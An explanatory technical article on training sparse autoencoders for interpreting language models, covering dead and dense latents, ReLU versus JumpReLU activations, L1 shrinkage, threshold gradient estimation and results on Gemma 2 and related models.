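In another post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers suggested that these latents never found a useful decoder direction, so whenever one fires, the gradient pushes its activation down. The encoder can lower the activation by putting weight on an entry of x that is nearly constant, which works like a more negative bias. For example, suppose one entry is nearly always 0 and its offset in c is 0.3. Subtracting c then gives the encoder −0.3 there on almost every input, and a weight of 2 on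 that entry lowers the pre-activation by 0.6. Every latent can use the same nearly constant entries, which could also explain why the encoder weights of these latents mostly pointed in the same direction.

Useful latents that fire rarely also learn slowly, as rarely active ReLU units do. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) proved that, in their model, a different update rule makes rare and common features learn at the same rate near a solution. For each input, the model repeatedly refines its estimate of the probability that each latent is on, rather than computing it with an encoder. That probability is never exactly zero, so no latent loses its gradient completely. On artificial data, the model detected rare features with few misses or false alarms.

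### Why a solution with dead latents can be stable

Training can also get stuck in a solution that includes a dead latent. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) analyses SAE training using partial minima, which are solutions that can't be improved by changing only the encoder or only the decoder. The paper uses them to explain feature absorption, in which one latent takes over a special case of a broader concept. For example, one latent might fire only for Border Collies while another fires for the other three breeds in the data. The paper shows that hierarchical concepts make such patterns possible and that training can settle into them.

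Dead latents fit the same description, since small changes to their weights don't affect the reconstruction as long as they stay off. If the live latents are also at a partial minimum, small changes to the encoder or the decoder alone can't lower the loss, even if a dictionary that used every latent would have a much lower loss. Resampling escapes this minimum by making a large change to the weights. AuxK and ghost gradients instead change the loss, so the current weights are no longer at a minimum for the latents they affect.

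## Deciding whether a unit fires and how strongly: ReLU against JumpReLU

In the earlier example of five features in two dimensions, the negative bias that removed interference also lowered the reading for the feature that was present. JumpReLU avoids this by using a separate threshold to determine whether a latent fires.

### One number for two jobs

Suppose a feature has a value of 1 on some inputs and 3 on others, and is absent from the rest. The latent's pre-activation equals the feature's value when the feature is present, but interference from other features produces pre-activations of up to 0.6 when it is absent.

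| Pre-activation | ReLU, no bias | ReLU, bias of −0.6 | JumpReLU, threshold of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.6 (feature absent) | Up to 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 3 |

The bias removes the false activations but also reduces 1 and 3 to 0.4 and 2.4, and lengthening the decoder direction can't correct both values. Multiplying by 2.5 turns 0.4 into 1 but 2.4 into 6, while multiplying by 1.25 turns 2.4 into 3 but 0.4 into only 0.5. The scale with the smallest total squared error is about 1.28, which gives 0.51 and 3.08. The decoder's offset can't correct them either, because it adds the same amount whether or not the feature is present. If the feature always had a value of 1 when present, a scale of 2.5 would be exact, so the problem arises only for features that vary in strength.

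JumpReLU has a threshold θ above zero:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) motivates the use of JumpReLU in SAEs with a similar example. The threshold and the bias both switch the latent on at 0.6, so the threshold is no better at distinguishing true activations from false ones. Both would miss the feature on an input where its value was 0.5. They differ only in the values they let through when the latent is on.

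### What each penalty does to the values

The choice of penalty leads to the same two functions. Take a dictionary with a single direction of length 1, and an input at a distance x along it. With an L1 penalty, a code f costs

(x − f)² + λf

The slope of this cost with respect to f is −2(x − f) + λ, which is zero at f = x − λ/2. If that number is negative, the best allowed code is 0. The solution is therefore

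f = max(0, x − λ/2)

which is a ReLU with a bias of −λ/2. This function is known as soft thresholding.

If the penalty is instead a fixed charge of λ for being on at all, the size of f no longer affects it. The best active code is then x itself, at a total cost of λ, while staying off costs x². Being on is cheaper when x² is greater than λ, so

f = x if x > √λ, and 0 otherwise

This is hard thresholding, or a JumpReLU with a threshold of √λ. The cut-off is 0.6, as in the example, when λ is 1.2 in the first case and 0.36 in the second.

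The systematic underestimation of active values is called shrinkage. In *Tanh Penalty in Dictionary Learning*, Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues describe it as a side effect of the L1 penalty, which makes activations smaller as well as sparser. Even successful training produces shrinkage, because the shrunken value has the lowest loss. At x = 1 and λ = 1.2, a code of 0.4 has a squared error of 0.36 and a penalty of 0.48, for a total loss of 0.84, while the accurate code of 1 has a total loss of 1.2.

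Shrinkage can come from the activation function or from the penalty, so changing only one of them may not remove it. An SAE with JumpReLU and an L1 penalty could still reduce the penalty by making its encoder weights smaller. In an SAE with ReLU and a fixed penalty per active latent, the penalty would not favor smaller values, but any negative bias used to filter out interference would still shrink them.

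A network can also lower the L1 penalty just by rescaling its weights, as the 2011 networks could. SAE researchers usually prevent this by fixing every decoder direction at length 1, or by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction. Rescaling doesn't change the number of active latents, so penalizing that number instead avoids the problem.

### Zero-bias autoencoders

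Konda, Memisevic and Krueger (2014), in *Zero-Bias Autoencoders and the Benefits of Co-Adapting Features*, made the argument about selecting whether a unit fires and measuring how strongly ten years before JumpReLU SAEs. They noticed that autoencoders with the usual regularizers, such as input noise or a contraction penalty, tended to learn large negative hidden biases. These biases made the units selective but also restricted which inputs the network could reconstruct.

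In these autoencoders, each hidden unit uses the same weight vector for encoding and decoding. A unit with bias b and a weight vector of length s reconstructs an input at distance x along the vector as s(sx + b) when the unit is on. If s = 1, the reconstruction is exact for every positive x when there is no bias, but for none when the bias is −0.6. Keeping that bias and lengthening the vector to 1.25 makes the reconstruction exact only at x = 1.33. Konda and colleagues extend this to groups of units. Without biases, units with perpendicular weight vectors of length 1 can jointly reconstruct a continuous range of inputs in several dimensions. With negative biases, the autoencoder behaves more like a clustering method, which represents each region by a single point.

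They solved this by removing the biases and multiplying each unit's weighted sum by a selection function, which is 1 when the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The result, which they called a truncated rectified unit, is the same function as JumpReLU. In most experiments they set every threshold to 1 and minimized the reconstruction error with no additional regularizer. Because the threshold was fixed, they didn't need a gradient for it. To compute the gradient for the weights, they ignored the jump and used the same slopes as for an ordinary ReLU.

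After training, they removed the threshold and used an ordinary ReLU without a bias to produce features for a classifier. They did the same for the autoencoders they compared with theirs, and found that it made a contractive autoencoder's features much more useful than its sigmoid outputs. They therefore needed sparsity only as an aid to training, whereas an SAE has to keep its threshold because the sparse code is the intended output.

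On CIFAR10, without information about how the pixels are arranged, the truncated rectified autoencoder reached 63.8% accuracy after supervised fine-tuning, and 64.1% when the fine-tuning included dropout. Its threshold was 0.7, which a search had found to be best, rather than the usual 1. A contractive autoencoder reached 63.9%. Both autoencoders beat the best earlier result that Konda and colleagues knew of, but 64.1% and 63.9% differ by only 20 of the 10,000 test images, so this comparison doesn't show that the threshold helped.

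The evidence is better for video, which varies in more independent ways than still images. On Hollywood2, a set of film clips showing 12 kinds of human action, the truncated rectified autoencoder had an average precision of 50.4, compared with 45.2 for the contractive autoencoder and 41.0 for a clustering method. A version that also let through strongly negative values scored 49.8. On artificial videos of rotating random dots, an autoencoder with a threshold learned rotating wave patterns, while the contractive autoencoder's features looked like noise. This fits the theory, because each pixel in a random first frame can vary independently, so a few representative points can't cover the possibilities.

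Erichson, Yao and Mahoney (2019) named the function in *JumpReLU* and used it to protect image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause a mistake. They substituted it for ReLU in trained networks, without retraining, so that the threshold would suppress the weak activations that such changes cause. In one network that had already been trained on adversarial examples, this raised accuracy under attack from 60.43% to 70.25%. The attacker in that test knew the ReLU network but not the threshold, which favours the defence. A higher threshold also lowered accuracy on unaltered images. They chose the threshold by trying different values on validation data, and neither they nor Konda and colleagues trained it.

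### Training a threshold that has no gradient

Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave each latent its own threshold and trained the thresholds along with the weights. The encoder is f = JumpReLU(Wx + b), and the loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

where ‖f‖₀ is the L0. Ordinary gradients can't train the thresholds in this loss. Suppose a latent has a pre-activation of 1.2 and a threshold of 0.8. Raising the threshold to 0.81 changes neither the output nor the L0, so the gradient is zero. The same is true at every other threshold except 1.2, where the output jumps and the gradient is undefined.

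The average loss over many inputs changes smoothly with the threshold, even though the loss on each input changes in jumps. Raising the threshold slightly turns the latent off only on inputs whose pre-activations lie just above it.

The example with one direction shows what the slope of the average should be. Let p(θ) be the density of pre-activations at the threshold, so that raising θ by a small amount δ turns the latent off on a fraction p(θ)δ of inputs. Each of those inputs gains θ² in squared error and saves λ in penalty. The slope is

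(θ² − λ) p(θ)

which is zero at θ = √λ, the same hard threshold as before. With many latents, Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive

(E[I | z = θ] − λ) p(θ), with I = 2θ d·(x − x̂)

where d is the latent's decoder direction. The average of I over inputs at the threshold plays the role of θ². It measures how much the reconstruction would suffer if the latent turned off there.

Estimating this slope from a batch of data is harder, because hardly any pre-activation exactly equals θ. Kernel density estimation, a standard way to estimate a density from a sample, solves this by using the inputs whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around θ. The bandwidth ε is the width of the window, and the kernel K is a function that determines how much each nearby point counts. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a rectangular kernel, which is 1 inside the window and 0 outside.

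They build the estimate into training with a straight-through estimator. The forward pass uses the real JumpReLU and the real count of active latents. The backward pass replaces their derivatives with respect to θ by

- for JumpReLU: −(θ/ε) K((z − θ)/ε)
- for the count: −(1/ε) K((z − θ)/ε)

Both substitute derivatives are negative inside the window because a higher threshold lowers the output and the count. Each input inside the window contributes (I − λ)/ε to the gradient on θ, and every other input contributes nothing. The average of these contributions over the batch is exactly the kernel estimate of the slope above, so the substitute derivatives estimate the true gradient of the expected loss.

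For example, suppose that θ is 0.6, ε is 0.02 and λ is 0.5. In a batch of 4,000 inputs, 40 have pre-activations between 0.59 and 0.61, half of them on each side of the threshold. If this is the only latent, the 20 inputs just above the threshold have a perfect reconstruction, so I is 0. The 20 just below have an error of about 0.6, so I is about 2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72. The average is 0.36, which is θ², as it should be. The gradient is

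40 × (0.36 − 0.5) / (4,000 × 0.02) = −0.07

so training raises the threshold, and it keeps doing so until θ reaches about 0.71, the square root of 0.5.

A narrow bandwidth makes the estimate noisy because few inputs fall within the window, while a wide one biases it by including inputs that a small change in the threshold wouldn't affect. Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose a bandwidth of 0.001, after scaling the activations so that their mean squared length was 1. Triangular, Gaussian and other kernels gave similar results to the rectangular one.

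In this method, the L0 penalty trains only the thresholds. The encoder and decoder weights get their gradients from the reconstruction error alone, as in a TopK SAE, so nothing pushes the active values down.

### Results on Gemma 2 9B

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU with TopK and Gated SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, Google's open language model with 9 billion parameters. A Gated SAE, which some of the same researchers introduced earlier in 2024, computes two pre-activations for each latent. If the first is positive, the latent fires with the value of the second. In the version they tested, the weight vectors for the two pre-activations differ only by a scale factor. For example, if the first is w·x − 0.6 and the second is w·x, the latent outputs w·x when w·x exceeds 0.6.

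A Gated SAE with shared weights is equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE, so any difference between them must come from training. Gated training applies an L1 penalty to the first pre-activation and needs an extra loss term. TopK also doesn't shrink the values it keeps, but its cut-off for each input depends on the other latents.

Each SAE had about 131,000 latents and was trained on 8 billion tokens. The researchers took activations at three depths in the model and three places at each depth: the attention sublayer's output, the MLP sublayer's output, and the residual stream, which is the running total to which every layer adds its output. To measure fidelity, they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and recorded how much worse the model predicted the next token.

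At the same L0, JumpReLU reconstructions were consistently better than Gated ones and as good as or slightly better than TopK ones. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call this a mild improvement. They tested only one model in detail, though they mention similar preliminary results on Pythia, another family of language models.

The study has no plain ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, so its case against ReLU is indirect. Shi and colleagues review earlier experiments in which Gated SAEs, at many places in a model, needed only about half the L0 of a ReLU SAE to reach the same fidelity. Most of that improvement came from better dictionary directions, and only a small part came from removing shrinkage. Shrinkage, as in the example of 0.4 in place of 1, is a real defect of ReLU SAEs, but it isn't the main reason that newer SAEs reconstruct better.

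JumpReLU SAEs and TopK SAEs trained with AuxK had few dead latents, even without resampling. The original Gated method used resampling, but about 40% of its latents were still dead at the middle depth, which a modified penalty fixed. A latent counted as dead if it fired on fewer than 1 in 10 million tokens, which meant at most once in the sample of about 10.2 million tokens.

The low count is a little surprising, because JumpReLU has a larger dead region than ReLU. A pre-activation between 0 and the threshold gives the latent's weights no gradient, and if it is also outside the window, the threshold gets none either. It probably helps that the thresholds began at 0.001, so the latents behaved almost like ordinary ReLUs at first, and that the penalty increased gradually over the first 40 million tokens.

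The researchers also tested whether better reconstruction made latents harder to interpret. Five people judged whether each latent they saw mostly had a single meaning, answering yes, maybe or no without knowing which kind of SAE it came from. The ratings were similar for all three kinds, but with only 135 ratings for each, the study could have missed a difference of several percentage points.

In a larger automated test, the language model Gemini Flash wrote a description of each latent and then used that description to predict the latent's activations. The predictions were slightly more accurate for JumpReLU than for Gated latents, but accuracy varied much more within each kind than between the two kinds. Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the descriptions, so the test doesn't show how well the descriptions apply to new text.

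JumpReLU and TopK did have more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did.

### Changes to the recipe since 2024

Google's later SAEs still use JumpReLU. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection that covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) presents the collection as a tool for studying jailbreaks and differences between a model's stated reasoning and its internal state.

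McDougall and colleagues kept the bandwidth and the initial thresholds at 0.001 but replaced the penalty of λ per active latent with a penalty on the squared difference between the L0 and a target. This lets the experimenter choose the L0 in advance, as with TopK, rather than find a suitable λ by trial and error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already shown that a penalty of this kind brings the L0 close to its target with about the same fidelity. Their version applies to each token separately, so it also discourages the L0 from varying between tokens. Gemma Scope 2 adds a second penalty on latents that fire too often.

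He and colleagues kept the same bandwidth for their JumpReLU SAEs on Qwen3 models. They chose JumpReLU because of earlier results and did not compare it with other kinds of SAE.

Anthropic researchers published a different recipe in January 2025. In place of the L0 penalty they use

λ Σ tanh(4 fᵢ‖dᵢ‖)

where ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of latent i's decoder direction. The tanh function rises steeply near zero and then levels off at 1, so this penalty behaves like L1 for small activations and like a count for large ones. If the decoder direction has length 1, an activation of 0.1 costs 0.38λ, one of 0.5 costs 0.96λ, and one of 3 costs practically λ. The slope at 0.1 is 3.4λ, but at 1 it is only 0.005λ. Weak activations therefore get a strong push towards zero, while strong ones hardly shrink.

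The recipe also lets the straight-through gradient reach all the SAE's parameters, not just the thresholds, so the sparsity penalty also trains the encoder. It adds a small penalty on latents that are off, which gives them a gradient even when they are far below their thresholds. The researchers found this extremely helpful for reducing dead latents. They describe the recipe as a useful starting point and had not tested every choice separately.

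A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, compares the two training methods from a user's point of view. The original method took about 2 billion tokens to train. For roughly the first billion, the L0 hardly fell, and a stronger penalty seemed to make no difference. It also never worked in a toy model. With Anthropic's method, the L0 responded to the penalty much as it does in L1 training, and the method worked in toy models.

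The settings may be part of the explanation. The table gives the initial threshold and the bandwidth as percentages of the typical length of an activation vector. Anthropic scales this length to the square root of the number of dimensions, so the percentages are for a model with 4,096 dimensions. The last row gives the settings that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used on SynthSAEBench, their benchmark of artificial activations.

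| Recipe | Initial threshold | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Anthropic | 1.7% | 3.1% |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 3.6% | 3.6% |

The two newer recipes use windows more than 30 times as wide, so many more inputs help train each threshold. Their thresholds also start higher. In the original recipe, the Adam optimizer trains the logarithm of the threshold with a learning rate of 0.00007, so the logarithm can move by at most roughly that much per step on average. A tenfold increase in the threshold takes about 33,000 steps, or 135 million tokens, even if every step goes in the same direction. With noisy gradients it would take much longer.

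### How JumpReLU compares with newer alternatives

BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, is now a common alternative. It keeps the largest pre-activations across a batch of inputs rather than a fixed number for each input. With k = 50 and a batch of 1,000 inputs, it keeps the 50,000 largest, so one input can have 20 active latents and another 90. This works like a JumpReLU with one threshold for all latents. According to the LessWrong post, most practitioners prefer BatchTopK because it is much easier to train, even though separate thresholds should in theory be better when latents need different cut-offs.

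The true features in SynthSAEBench are known, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could treat each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature. They scored it with F1, which is high only if the latent fires on most inputs that contain the feature and on few that don't. At an L0 of 20 or 25, JumpReLU and BatchTopK had nearly identical F1 scores and similar reconstructions.

Matryoshka SAEs, rather than ReLU or JumpReLU SAEs, had the highest F1 on the benchmark, at about 0.88, despite their poor reconstructions. They used BatchTopK to select latents in this comparison, so their advantage came from how they organize the dictionary. Ordinary classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97. All the SAEs missed more features at a low L0 and produced more false alarms at a high one, so setting the cut-off is a compromise with any of the activation functions.

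On a real model, Gemma 2 2B, the LessWrong post found that when the L0 was high, 16 latents from JumpReLU SAEs trained with Anthropic's recipe predicted a property of the text better than 16 latents from BatchTopK SAEs. The post suggests that JumpReLU's separate thresholds stayed near their correct values even when the overall L0 was too high, but it doesn't test this explanation.

These differences are small compared with the gap between any SAE and a supervised classifier. McDougall and colleagues write that they are now less excited about research into new SAE architectures than about using SAEs to trace computations and debug strange behaviour.

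### When ReLU with an L1 penalty is still useful

JumpReLU adds a threshold for each latent, plus two settings, the bandwidth and the initial threshold, that may need adjusting for a new kind of data. Each training step takes little compute because JumpReLU needs no sorting, unlike TopK, and no second pass through the SAE. The main drawbacks are that training takes many steps and that it is hard to tell early on whether it is working.

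The jump can also be a disadvantage. With a threshold of 0.6, JumpReLU maps a pre-activation of 0.59 to 0 and one of 0.61 to 0.61, so a tiny change in the input can take a latent from inactive to substantially active. A ReLU with a bias of −0.6 maps the same two values to 0 and 0.01.

Plain ReLU with an L1 penalty has neither problem. It remains a standard baseline and is convenient for small experiments because it can be trained without substitute gradients. According to the LessWrong post, it also tends to settle at the true L0 in toy models for any reasonable penalty strength, and does so more reliably than JumpReLU with Anthropic's recipe. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the penalty gradually, their L1 SAEs had no problem with dead latents.

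On most of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests, the L1 SAEs did worse than JumpReLU and BatchTopK. But when they made each feature's strength vary widely between inputs, the L1 SAEs' dictionary directions matched the true features better than those of any other kind of SAE. The worked example might suggest the opposite, since features of varying strength are the ones a bias measures badly. They don't know why this happened. However, the score compares only directions, so it doesn't count shrinkage as an error. An SAE can find the right direction for a feature and still consistently underestimate its value.

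## Latents that fire on a large share of inputs

Some latents fire too often, the opposite problem to dead ones. Researchers usually call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens, and some fire on as many as half. The tokens that activate a dense latent often have nothing obvious in common, which makes the latent hard to describe.

In the comparison on Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more dense latents than Gated SAEs, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06% of about 131,000 latents were dense, which is at most 78. These can still be a large share of the active latents. If 78 latents each fired on 30% of tokens, about 23 of them would be active on an average token, and the L0 of these SAEs was below 100. The difference between the architectures also depends on the cut-off, because Gated SAEs had about as many latents firing on more than 1% of tokens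 as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more when L0 was high.

The percentage of dense latents is higher in small dictionaries. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) examined an SAE with 16,384 latents on the last layer of the smaller model Gemma 2 2B. Its figures imply that about 105 of those latents, or 0.6%, were dense.

Researchers disagree about what dense latents are. Some think they are artifacts of training that reduce reconstruction error without matching anything the model represents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found them less interpretable than other latents, which fits this view. Others think some of the model's own signals are dense. For example, a model needs to track its position in a sentence at every token, so a latent that follows this signal should fire often.

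### Why an L0 penalty tolerates them

Averaged over many tokens, the L0 penalty is λ times the sum of all the latents' activation frequencies. As with layers A and B, it doesn't matter how the activations are spread across units, so ten latents that each fire on 1% of tokens add the same penalty as one that fires on 10%. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that a dense latent can therefore form whenever it reduces the reconstruction error enough.

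The L0 penalty is also the same for a large activation as for a small one. In the earlier single-direction example, the latent had a cut-off of 0.6 with either an L0 penalty of λ = 0.36 or an L1 penalty of λ = 1.2. If the input has a value of 5 along that direction, leaving the latent off gives a squared error of 25. Turning it on gives a total loss of 0.36 with L0 and 5.64 with L1. A latent that often takes large values therefore adds much less to the loss under L0, although L1 wouldn't keep it off either.

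Gated SAEs, which had fewer dense latents, use a form of L1 penalty. In the discussion of *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, one of the developers guessed that replacing the L0 penalty with L1 would remove the dense latents from JumpReLU SAEs. They had not tested this, but they knew that the change made reconstructions worse at a given sparsity.

### Why dense latents come in pairs

Many dense latents have a partner that points in almost exactly the opposite direction. To measure this, Sun and colleagues multiplied the cosine similarity of two latents' encoder directions by that of their decoder directions. A latent's antipodality score is the largest such product it has with any other latent. If the similarities are −0.97 and −0.96, the product is 0.93. Two near-identical latents would also score high, but they checked and found no such duplicates.

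Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern appeared in both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, and in both GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop version of the study, reports that the two members of a pair never fire together.

The pairs arise because a rectified latent with no bias can represent only one side of a signed quantity, as in the ReLU autoencoders discussed earlier. The SAE therefore needs a second latent for the other side.

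| Signed value u | First latent | Second latent | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −3 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Activation frequency | 50% | 50% | |

Glorot and colleagues warned of this doubling of units in 2011. Concatenated ReLU makes the pair explicit by returning both max(0, z) and max(0, −z). Fleuret lists it among the variants of ReLU in *Deep learning / 6.2. Rectifiers*.

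A JumpReLU threshold makes both latents fire less often, but both may still be dense. If u is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a threshold of 0.5 makes each latent fire on 31% of tokens, and neither fires on the remaining 38%. The threshold would have to exceed 1.28 to bring each frequency below 10%, and the SAE would then miss most values of u.

The SAE could instead use one latent with a large positive bias, as Refinetti and Goldt's narrow autoencoders did. That latent would fire on nearly every token and add 1 to the L0 each time. A pair with a threshold of 0.5 adds only 0.62 per token on average, so an L0 penalty favours the pair if the dictionary has room for the extra latent.

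The pairs are therefore evidence that the SAE represents signed quantities, but not that the model uses them, because the SAE would also need two latents to represent random variation along a direction.

### Removing the dense subspace

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the training method or from the activations. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, then removed from the activations the subspace spanned by its dense latents, meaning all the directions that combinations of those latents can produce. They trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they trained a third SAE after instead removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. They ran the experiment with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

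SAEs trained with the dense subspace removed learned almost no dense latents. Control SAEs, trained with a different set of directions removed, still had many. More training didn't get rid of dense latents, as their number levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

This rules out the simplest version of the artifact view, in which training produces dense latents regardless of the data. Something in those directions causes the dense latents. But the experiment doesn't show that the model has a dense feature there. Suppose 50 unrelated features, each present on 1% of tokens, have a component along the same direction. At least one of them is then present on about 39% of tokens, so a latent along that direction could be dense. Removing the direction would remove the latent, even though every underlying feature is sparse. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of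 this kind.

The control also matched only the number of latents. The dense subspace probably contains much more of the activations' variance, so removing it may have changed the reconstruction task more than the control did. A control that removed an equal amount of variance would have been a stricter test.

Even if the signals are dense, individual latents may not match them. The workshop version found that SAEs with different random starting weights learned the same dense subspace but different dense latents within it. Layers C and D from earlier show how this can happen, since they were equally sparse but only C had separate units for u and v. When u and v are always present, the sparsity term barely favors C over D. The evidence therefore supports the title's "features, not bugs" better for the subspace than for each latent in it.

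### What dense latents respond to

To find out what dense latents do, Sun and colleagues studied SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection for Gemma 2, at every layer of the 2B model. They used automatic tests to sort these latents into six classes.

| Class | What the latents follow | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation above 0.4 in size |
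| Context-binding | A topic in the current text | Over 75% of changed completions shift the intended way |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next-token scores | Over 20% of the encoder vector's length in 10 such directions |
| Alphabet | First letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens share it |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Predicts firing with a score above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance |
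| Principal-component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

Latents that track sentences and paragraphs occur mainly before layer 10, and meaningful-word latents also occur in early layers. Context-binding latents are typical of the middle layers. The share of dense latents rises in the last two layers, where alphabet and nullspace latents help determine the output.

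How often a latent fires can depend on how broad its category is. Among the alphabet latents at layer 25, one for tokens beginning with R fired on 16% of tokens, while one for tokens beginning with "br" fired on 0.6%. Of the 114 alphabet latents at that layer, 21 were dense.

Context-binding latents seem to change their meaning from one text to another. One pair at layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. To test whether such latents affect the output, Sun and colleagues had the model continue a text while they pushed its activations towards one latent in a pair. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged which latent's example passages the continuation resembled.

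For the 11 pairs that steered best, the judge found 2 to 5% of cases unclear when the example passages came from the same text, and 53 to 80% when they came from other texts. This suggests that the latents mark whichever topic is active, but Sun and colleagues can't rule out a single abstract meaning that neither they nor the judge recognised.

The strongest evidence that the model uses a dense signal comes from nullspace latents. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final activation vector by the unembedding matrix. Some directions contribute very little to any score, but activations can still be large along them. At layer 25, about 40% of dense latents pointed substantially into the ten weakest directions, compared with only 0.4% of all latents.

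Such a direction can still affect how confident the model is. Before computing the scores, Gemma divides the vector by its root mean square, which is proportional to its length. Suppose the vector has a component of 3 that affects the scores directly and a component of 4 that doesn't. Its length is 5, so dividing by the length reduces the first component to 0.6. Without the second component, it would be 1. If the gap between two tokens' scores is twice the first component, the more likely token has a probability of 77% with the second component and 88% without it. The second component therefore makes the prediction less certain, which means its entropy is higher.

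Sun and colleagues tested this by replacing the activations along each nullspace latent's direction with a fixed value and measuring the change in entropy. Several nullspace latents had much larger effects than 50 random latents, and removing the signal from one pair lowered the entropy, as in the example. The effect shrank substantially when they held the normalization factor fixed. This supports the proposed mechanism and shows that at least one dense signal influences the model's predictions. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy.

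The six classes cover fewer than half of the dense latents. The detailed analysis used one model, with one dictionary size and sparsity setting per layer. Some of the unexplained latents may still be artifacts. For example, a group of dense latents points along the decoder's offset and could be related to the always-on latents that Simon and colleagues traced to an uncentred mean.

### Penalizing high frequencies

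Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a change to the loss could remove dense latents from JumpReLU SAEs. They warned that JumpReLU SAEs might then lose their reconstruction advantage over Gated SAEs, which may already be close to the best reconstruction possible without dense latents.

Smith and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tried such a change in 2025. If pᵢ is the activation frequency of latent i in a batch, their penalty has the form

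λ Σ pᵢ(1 + pᵢ/p₀)

The first part is the ordinary L0 penalty, and the second grows with the square of the frequency. The constant p₀ is the frequency at which the two parts are equal. With p₀ = 0.1, the penalty for a latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens is 1% larger than under L0, while the penalty for one that fires on 40% is five times its L0 value.

The researchers trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty largely eliminated dense latents and left the rest of the frequency distribution almost unchanged. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the L0 penalty at the same sparsity but still compared favourably with TopK and Gated SAEs, so JumpReLU's advantage over them in this test didn't depend on dense latents.

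The effect on interpretability depends on how we average the scores. Suppose 9,990 latents fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, while 10 fire on half of all tokens and score 0.1. The plain average is 0.90. If we weight each latent by how often it fires, the average is 0.63, which better describes the latents active on a typical token. Smith and colleagues saw no clear pattern with plain averages. With weighted averages, the new penalty tended to do better than the L0 penalty, although Gated SAEs seemed best at low L0.

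They were unsure whether this was an improvement, partly because the penalty might just split a dense latent into several less frequent ones that are equally hard to interpret. With p₀ = 0.1, one latent that fires on 40% of tokens incurs a penalty of 2λ, while four that each fire on a separate 10% incur a total of only 0.8λ, with the same L0. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* objects that if the original latents describe a dense subspace, splitting them could take the dictionary further from the model's own features even as interpretability scores improve.

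Google DeepMind trained all the SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 with a frequency penalty, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. McDougall and colleagues report that an aggressive version of the penalty removed every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens in a sample of about 51 million. Among the remaining latents, the more frequent ones were still slightly less interpretable. Their evaluation doesn't compare these SAEs with otherwise identical ones trained without the penalty, so it is unclear how much the penalty worsens reconstruction.

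Removing an SAE's dense latents leaves any dense signal in the activations. If a signal is present on every token and each latent can fire on at most 10% of tokens, the SAE must either use at least ten latents to represent the signal or leave part of it out.

### When one direction dominates

Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* how a real signal can produce arbitrary latents. They examined models in which a few entries of the activation vector become extremely large on some tokens. In the middle layers of the ten models they trained SAEs on, 70 to 99.9% of the variance lay along the first principal component.

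A TopK SAE can represent this direction in many ways. If the input has a value of 3 along it, one latent pointing in the same direction can reconstruct that value with an activation of 3. Two latents tilted 60° to opposite sides can also do so with an activation of 3 each, because their sideways parts cancel. TopK doesn't favor the single latent as long as both tilted ones fit within k, and the direction of the tilt is arbitrary. Each model's SAE had between 38 and 106 of these partly aligned latents, and at most 2.6% of them had a close match in an SAE trained from different starting weights.

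These latents can look very important because removing one of the tilted pair leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, which can badly disrupt the model. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no match in another training run.

An L1 penalty discourages the tilted solution, because its activations add up to 6 instead of 3. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents with a match rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and reconstruction hardly changed. Ordinary ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty scored 95% to 100% on all eight models tested. A JumpReLU variant that sets its thresholds from the data had the same problem as TopK in the models most dominated by one direction.

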